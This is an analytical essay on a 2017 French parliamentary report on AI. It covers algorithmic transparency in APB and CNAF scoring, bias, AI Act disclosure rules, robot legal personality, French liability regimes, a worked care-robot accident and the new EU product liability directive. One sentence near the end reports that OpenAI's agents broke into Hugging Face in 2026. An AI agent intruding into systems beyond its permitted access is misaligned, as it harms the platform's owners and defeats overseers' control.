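The French controversy at the time concerned Admission Post-Bac (APB), the national system that matched school leavers to university places. APB did not learn from data. When a non-selective degree had too many applicants, it ranked them by home district, order of preference and family situation, then drew lots. Officials had written these rules, and anyone could have understood them, but the education ministry did not share the code. After a pupils' association, Droits des lycéens, pressed for it, the ministry handed over part of it on paper in October 2016.

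The Digital Republic Act, which became law that same month, addressed this kind of secrecy. A public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must tell that person so and, on request, explain the algorithm's main rules. A decree of 14 March 2017, the day OPECST adopted the report, required the explanation to also cover the data used, their sources, and the weights applied to the person's case. The CNIL then gave the ministry formal notice over APB, objecting that the system decided some cases with no human involvement and that applicants received too little information. Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. The law that set up Parcoursup partly exempted universities' own selection methods from the new right to an explanation, and in 2020 the Constitutional Council required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round.

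A later case tests the rapporteurs' view of bias more directly. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores each household that receives benefits from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to have been overpaid, and sends inspectors to those with high scores. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions, in which low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit all raised the score. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International France, challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

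CNAF defends the score by saying that it directs checks to the files most likely to contain errors. This may well be true, since people with irregular earnings have to declare them more often and under more complicated rules, and so make more mistakes. In that case, correcting the data would not stop poor households from being inspected more than others. Whether that is acceptable is a question about the score's purpose, which the rapporteurs' account of bias leaves out. The method was also a simple statistical formula of the kind the rapporteurs would have called transparent, but claimants could not see it.

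Proposal 11 offers a different remedy, which is to make the profession more diverse so that it would be more alert to discrimination. De Ganay and Gillot noted that women held 28% of digital jobs, compared with 48% of other jobs, and that many of the women in digital jobs were secretaries. At the adoption meeting, Fabienne Keller recalled her physics teacher's remark that the number of women in science is a product of factors all smaller than one. For example, if women are 80% as likely as men to continue at each of four stages, 41 women remain for every 100 men. Laboratories can correct only the last of these factors by recruiting more fairly.

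The rapporteurs gave no evidence that diverse teams notice more bias, though Joy Buolamwini's work is a good example. Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT, found that face-detection software failed on her own face. This led her to the problem, which she and Timnit Gebru measured in 2018. They showed that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

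Measuring bias can require data that privacy law protects. A lender that doesn't know its customers' ethnic origin can't easily tell whether it refuses some groups more often. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed part of the AI Act, therefore lets companies and public bodies use sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do this only when other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

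### Knowing when it is a machine

The charter would also have guaranteed that citizens always know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human. It would have limited how closely androids and chatbots may imitate living beings, though the rapporteurs did not specify the limits. De Ganay told OPECST that living alongside such machines called for close attention to empathy and emotion. In 2017 few people could have mistaken a chatbot for a person for long, but that mistake is now easy to make.

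This is the demand that the law has come closest to meeting. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As FEDIL explains, companies must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. That exception makes the guarantee slightly weaker than the rapporteurs' "always". Generated text, images, sound and video must carry a mark that software can detect, and deepfakes have separate labelling rules. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code on marking.

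Labelling a machine does not make it less lifelike, and the Act sets no general limit on imitation. Since 2 December 2026, however, it has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, if that is their purpose or if they lack reasonable safeguards to prevent this.

### Which duties apply today

Most of the Act's other duties on these subjects cover only high-risk systems, so the postponement applies to them.

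| Demand in Proposal 2 | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Human overseers can halt the system safely | Not yet |
| Traceability | Automatic logs | Not yet |
| Explainability | Instructions that let users interpret results | Not yet |
| | Right of affected people to an explanation | In doubt |
| Fairness | Examination of data for bias | Not yet |
| | Permission to use sensitive data to find bias | In force |
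| Disclosure | Notice of AI, marks and deepfake labels | In force |

The postponement leaves the right to an explanation in doubt. Article 86, which creates the right, is not postponed, but it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a person in France who wants an explanation from a public body has a surer claim under the 2016 Act.

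Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its makers significantly change its design. Public authorities, however, must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. If CNAF's score counts as high-risk, the fund could have until then to meet the requirements on logs, oversight and bias.

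## Who answers for harm, and whether a robot can be a legal person

Someone hurt by a machine normally sues a person or a company. In 2017 some lawyers feared that learning machines would leave victims with nobody to sue, and proposed making robots legal persons. The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, preferred to look for a way to share liability among the people who build and use robots. They discussed this only in their analysis, and none of their fifteen proposals covers liability.

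### The case for robot personality

Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer who had spoken at the law round table, had drafted a charter of robot rights. It would make robots artificial beings with a special legal personality and a right to dignity. A footnote in the text published by the Assemblée nationale limits that right to the personal data a robot holds, so it would mostly protect the people around the robot.

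Bensoussan thought existing laws, such as the 1978 data protection act, were inadequate for machines that learn, make some decisions freely and record what happens near them. He wanted general rules for all robots, special rules for each type, and ethical, cultural and technical standards. He also thought robots might own what they create, an idea the rapporteurs rejected. Under his proposal, every robot would have an emergency stop, which suggests he was thinking of a legal device more than a new kind of citizen.

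Members of the European Parliament came to the idea of legal personhood for robots through the problem of compensation. They adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February, less than a month before OPECST's vote. They argued that robots that learn from experience behave in ways their makers can't foresee. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool, and the harder it is for a court to identify who should pay.

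The MEPs therefore asked the European Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. The last was "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, the MEPs were thinking of legal questions they could foresee arising within 10 to 15 years. They asked the Commission only to consider the idea, and the same resolution stated that for now a human must be responsible, not a robot.

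Making a robot a legal person would resemble how the law already treats companies, which can own money, sign contracts and lose lawsuits despite having no mind or body. If a robot had a fund of its own, a victim could claim against the fund without working out whether the engineer, the programmer or the owner was to blame.

### The rapporteurs' answer

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, called themselves "very reserved" about legal personality for robots and were not convinced it would be useful. They also asked whether the person would be the whole robot or just its artificial intelligence. Software can move from one robot body to another, so the body might be only a temporary container. The law would then need different rules for the body and the software, particularly on liability. They compared this to the king's two bodies, the subject of work by the historian Ernst Kantorowicz.

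Copying makes it harder to decide what counts as the legal person. If ten thousand robots run the same software and the software is one person, a single bad accident could empty the fund that protects everyone else. If each robot is a separate person, the law must decide whether its debts transfer when its software is moved to a new body. But legislators could settle such questions by convention, as they do for a company's debts in a merger, and the MEPs' register would have been a start.

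The rapporteurs gave a better reason ten pages later, when discussing liability. They wanted solutions that would not let the industry, starting with robot manufacturers, escape responsibility. They did not develop this point, and concluded that it was "urgent to wait" because the question did not deserve to be asked yet. This conclusion mostly defers the question, so even people who expect robots to become legal persons eventually could have agreed with it, as could those who think they never should.

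### Objections of principle

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois, had already rejected legal personality for robots. In *European civil law rules in robotics*, a 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, she called it "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Human beings have legal personality because they are human. Companies have it through a legal fiction, but people always act for them. A robot fits neither model, since it has no consciousness or will, and supporters of the idea want to make it a person precisely because nobody is directing it. Nevejans also feared that robots would acquire rights along with their duties, such as a right not to be destroyed.

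In April 2018 more than 150 European specialists, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter with similar objections. They thought the MEPs had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also pointed out that a trust, in which somebody manages assets on the robot's behalf, would still require a human trustee.

A robot's lack of consciousness is a weak objection to legal personality, because companies aren't conscious either. The lack of a human representative is more serious, but a statute could require one. The main difficulty is money, and more capable robots wouldn't remove it. In practice, the money in a robot's fund would come from its maker or owner. If they must also pay whatever the fund can't cover, personality adds little to ordinary insurance. If they don't, they can use the robot to cap their losses. With 40,000 euros in the fund and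 100,000 euros of harm, the victim would be 60,000 euros short. The rapporteurs' worry about manufacturers was therefore a good reason to reject this kind of personality in 2017.

### Four existing regimes

The rapporteurs listed four sets of rules in French law that might apply to an accident with a robot.

| Regime | Who pays | Difficulty with a learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective products | The producer | The dangerous behaviour may appear after the sale |
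| Animals | The owner or user | A robot is not an animal |
| Acts of others | For example, the parents of a child | A robot is not a person |
| Things | The custodian | Perhaps nobody directs the robot |

A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people may legitimately expect. The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but doesn't have to show that the producer was careless. EuRobotics, a coordination project for European robotics research, argued in a draft green paper of December 2012 that these rules work for manufacturing faults but don't suit robots that learn and then cause harm while interacting with people in an open environment. For such robots, it suggested borrowing from the rules on liability for harm caused by animals or children.

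Comparing robots to animals or children is attractive, but both comparisons raise legal problems. A dog acts on its own, and its owner must pay for the harm it does even if it has escaped, but a judge could hardly classify a robot as an animal without a new statute. Parents must pay for harm their young children cause even if they supervised them properly, but this rule presupposes that the child is a person, a status the rapporteurs hesitated to give robots.

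Liability for things applies when the product rules do not. French civil law treats a robot as a thing, and its custodian (*gardien*) is liable if it played an active part in the harm, for instance by moving or striking the victim. The custodian is whoever had the use, direction and control of the thing. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, set this definition in 1941, after a thief killed a postman with a car stolen from Dr Franck. The court held that Franck was no longer the car's custodian, so he was not liable as one.

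Arnaud Touati and Gary Cohen, whose 2016 article the rapporteurs cited, thought the test fitted autonomous systems badly. The user of an AI system is easy to identify, but if that user can only switch it on or off, it is harder to say who directs and controls it. Rodolphe Gélin and Olivier Guilhem of SoftBank Robotics asked whether the custodian of an autonomous robot would be the designer of its AI or the owner who had trained it.

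French courts have sometimes required very little control over an object to treat someone as its custodian. In 1984 the Cour de cassation held that a three-year-old was the custodian of a stick with which he had injured another child, although he was too young to understand the danger. A court that took this view could well find that someone who bought a robot, chose its tasks and could unplug it was its custodian.

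Courts have also sometimes split custody of a thing, notably after gas cylinders exploded, holding the maker liable for its internal structure and the user for how it is handled. This may be why the rapporteurs wrote that liability for things applies to the manufacturer when a security flaw causes the harm. The split is harder to make with a learning robot, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights that the designer set and that the robot may have changed while working for its owner.

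### Cascading liability and insurance

The rapporteurs suggested "cascading liability" for accidents involving robots. The maker of the robot's body, the designer of its AI, the user and the owner, if different from the user, could each bear a share, depending on the circumstances. Touati and Cohen wanted a similar chain that also included suppliers and distributors.

The name "cascade" is a little misleading, because the rapporteurs described dividing liability among the parties. In the cascade used in French press law, the publisher answers first, then the author if there is no publisher, then the printer. The rapporteurs did not explain how a court would set the shares or whether a victim could claim the whole sum from one party. They noted that businesses can already divide liability among themselves by contract, but such a contract does not bind an injured outsider.

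They also suggested considering special insurance for AI, perhaps compulsory. They were firmer about driverless cars, and thought the whole EU would eventually need compulsory insurance for them so that victims received full compensation.

The French insurance federation told the rapporteurs that it was too early to answer such questions because it could not see clearly how people would use AI. It added that law and insurance would keep up with new risks in any case, which pleased the rapporteurs. The insurers had a fair point about timing, since they can't tell which premium to charge without accident records. If one robot in 1,000 causes 100,000 euros of harm each year, the average cost is 100 euros per robot, but if one in 100 does, it is 1,000 euros. However, the records will come from the first accidents, and the victims of those accidents need compensation too.

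### An invented accident

In this invented example, a care company lends a robot to an elderly woman to help her out of bed. The robot gradually adapts its grip to her movements. One morning it lets go too soon and she breaks her hip, which causes 100,000 euros of harm.

Under the product rules in force in 2017, she could claim the full amount from the maker. Proving a defect might be easy if the robot simply opened its hand, but harder if the maker replied that she had moved unexpectedly. The maker could also argue that the robot had no such defect when sold, since it learned the bad grip in her home, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If either defence succeeded, she would get nothing from the maker under these rules.

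She could instead sue the care company as custodian. Courts presume that a thing's owner is its custodian, so the company would have to pay the full 100,000 euros even if it had done nothing wrong. But the claim would fail if the company convinced the court that it had no real direction or control over the robot. If the woman had owned and used the robot herself, she would probably have been its custodian and could not have brought this claim.

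Now suppose the court divides liability, with 50% for the maker, 30% for the AI designer and 20% for the care company as owner. The designer is bankrupt and has no insurance. If each party owes only its own share, the woman receives

$$50{,}000 + 20{,}000 = 70{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

and loses 30,000. If the parties are jointly liable, she can claim everything from the maker. The maker and the care company then divide the designer's share in proportion to their own, so the maker finally pays

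$$\frac{50}{50+20} \times 100{,}000 \approx 71{,}429 \text{ euros}$$

and the care company pays the remaining 28,571.

| Rule | What the victim receives (euros) |
|---|---|
| Product liability, maker's defences fail | 100,000 |
| Product liability, one defence succeeds | 0 |
| Care company is custodian | 100,000 |
| Care company is not custodian | 0 |
| Separate shares, designer bankrupt | 70,000 |
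| Joint liability, designer bankrupt | 100,000 |
| Robot is a person with a 40,000-euro fund and nobody else is liable | 40,000 |

The rapporteurs wrote only that each party might bear a share, which could mean either separate or joint liability. Ordinary French law would favour the woman, because courts normally let a victim claim the whole sum from any of the parties liable for the same harm. The Civil Code also made the maker of a defective component and the maker of the finished product jointly liable. A new statute that divided liability into shares would need to preserve this rule explicitly, or a defendant could argue that Parliament had abandoned it. Compulsory insurance for the designer would also have covered the missing 30,000 euros.

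### The ruling on Google's suggestions

The rapporteurs also asked who is liable for an algorithm without a robot body. An insurance company sued Google because its search engine suggested the word *escroc* ("crook") alongside the company's name. On 19 June 2013 the Cour de cassation ruled in Google's favour. It held that Google had not intended to express the insult, because the process behind the suggestions was purely automatic and its results were random. The rapporteurs concluded that, for the court, algorithms are "not guilty".

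This reads too much into the ruling. The claim against Google was for public insult, so it mattered whether the company had meant to express anything. A producer or custodian can be liable for a robot that drops a patient without having intended harm. If automatic operation were a general defence, companies could use it for almost anything their software did.

### What became of robot personality

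MEPs abandoned the idea within four years. In a resolution of 20 October 2020 they said AI systems did not need legal personality, and proposed making the people and companies that operate them liable. Operators of high-risk systems would have had to carry insurance and pay compensation even when they were not at fault, up to 2 million euros for death or injury. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly liable. The Commission did not adopt this scheme.

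Some American states have banned legal personality for AI by statute, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In September 2025 Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood. But in July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales discussed legal personality for AI as one possible response to cases where nobody is liable, though it did not recommend it.

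### The new product rules

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove fault by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, presuming that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI system did. According to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October. The rapporteurs had cited the paper's lead author, Arnaud Touati, on custody.

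The other proposal became *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), which replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. Its preamble, in the version from the Council of the European Union (2024), extends no-fault liability to software, including software built into other products.

Étienne Kowalski explained the changes in a report to the Paris Bar, *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (Kowalski, 2026). A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. The logs that Proposal 2 called for would be an obvious request. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Makers also remain responsible for software they control after the sale. Kowalski's example is a driverless car that crashes because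 of a faulty remote update.

These rules would help the woman in the invented case. The maker could no longer escape liability just because the bad grip appeared after the sale, if it came from software still under the maker's control. As Kowalski notes, she could sue the maker of the robot, the maker of the defective software, or both. She could therefore recover full compensation despite the designer's bankruptcy, as long as the robot's maker could pay. According to the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024), the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products.

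France must transpose the directive by that same date. On 9 December 2025 the deputy Sacha Houlié asked the justice minister when Parliament would receive a bill (Houlié, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). The ministry sent out a draft for consultation in January 2026. Kowalski found that the draft omitted compensation for lost personal data and for medically recognised psychological harm, and did not clearly state the liability of software component makers.

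On 25 November 2026, the Government presented a broad bill to adapt French law to EU rules, according to Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*. Parliament had still not adopted the previous such bill, as actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reports, so the new one has little chance of passing by the 9 December deadline, whichever directives it covers. If France misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a victim cannot rely directly on an untransposed directive against a private company.

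### Harm that the new rules leave out

Houlié points out that the directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. A loan applicant wrongly refused by a bank's neural network would therefore have to rely on other laws. The AI Liability Directive could have helped with some of these claims. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* reports that, without it, national courts are deciding case by case how designers and users share liability. This is close to what the rapporteurs imagined, though judges are doing it without a statute.

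Another gap concerns systems that cause harm before they are sold, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. The directive might not apply to a system still in testing, because such a system may not count as a product on the market or in service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who supports new liability legislation.

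In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a plenary debate on 22 October 2026 in which MEPs argued over this. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, and those fines do not compensate the people who were hurt.
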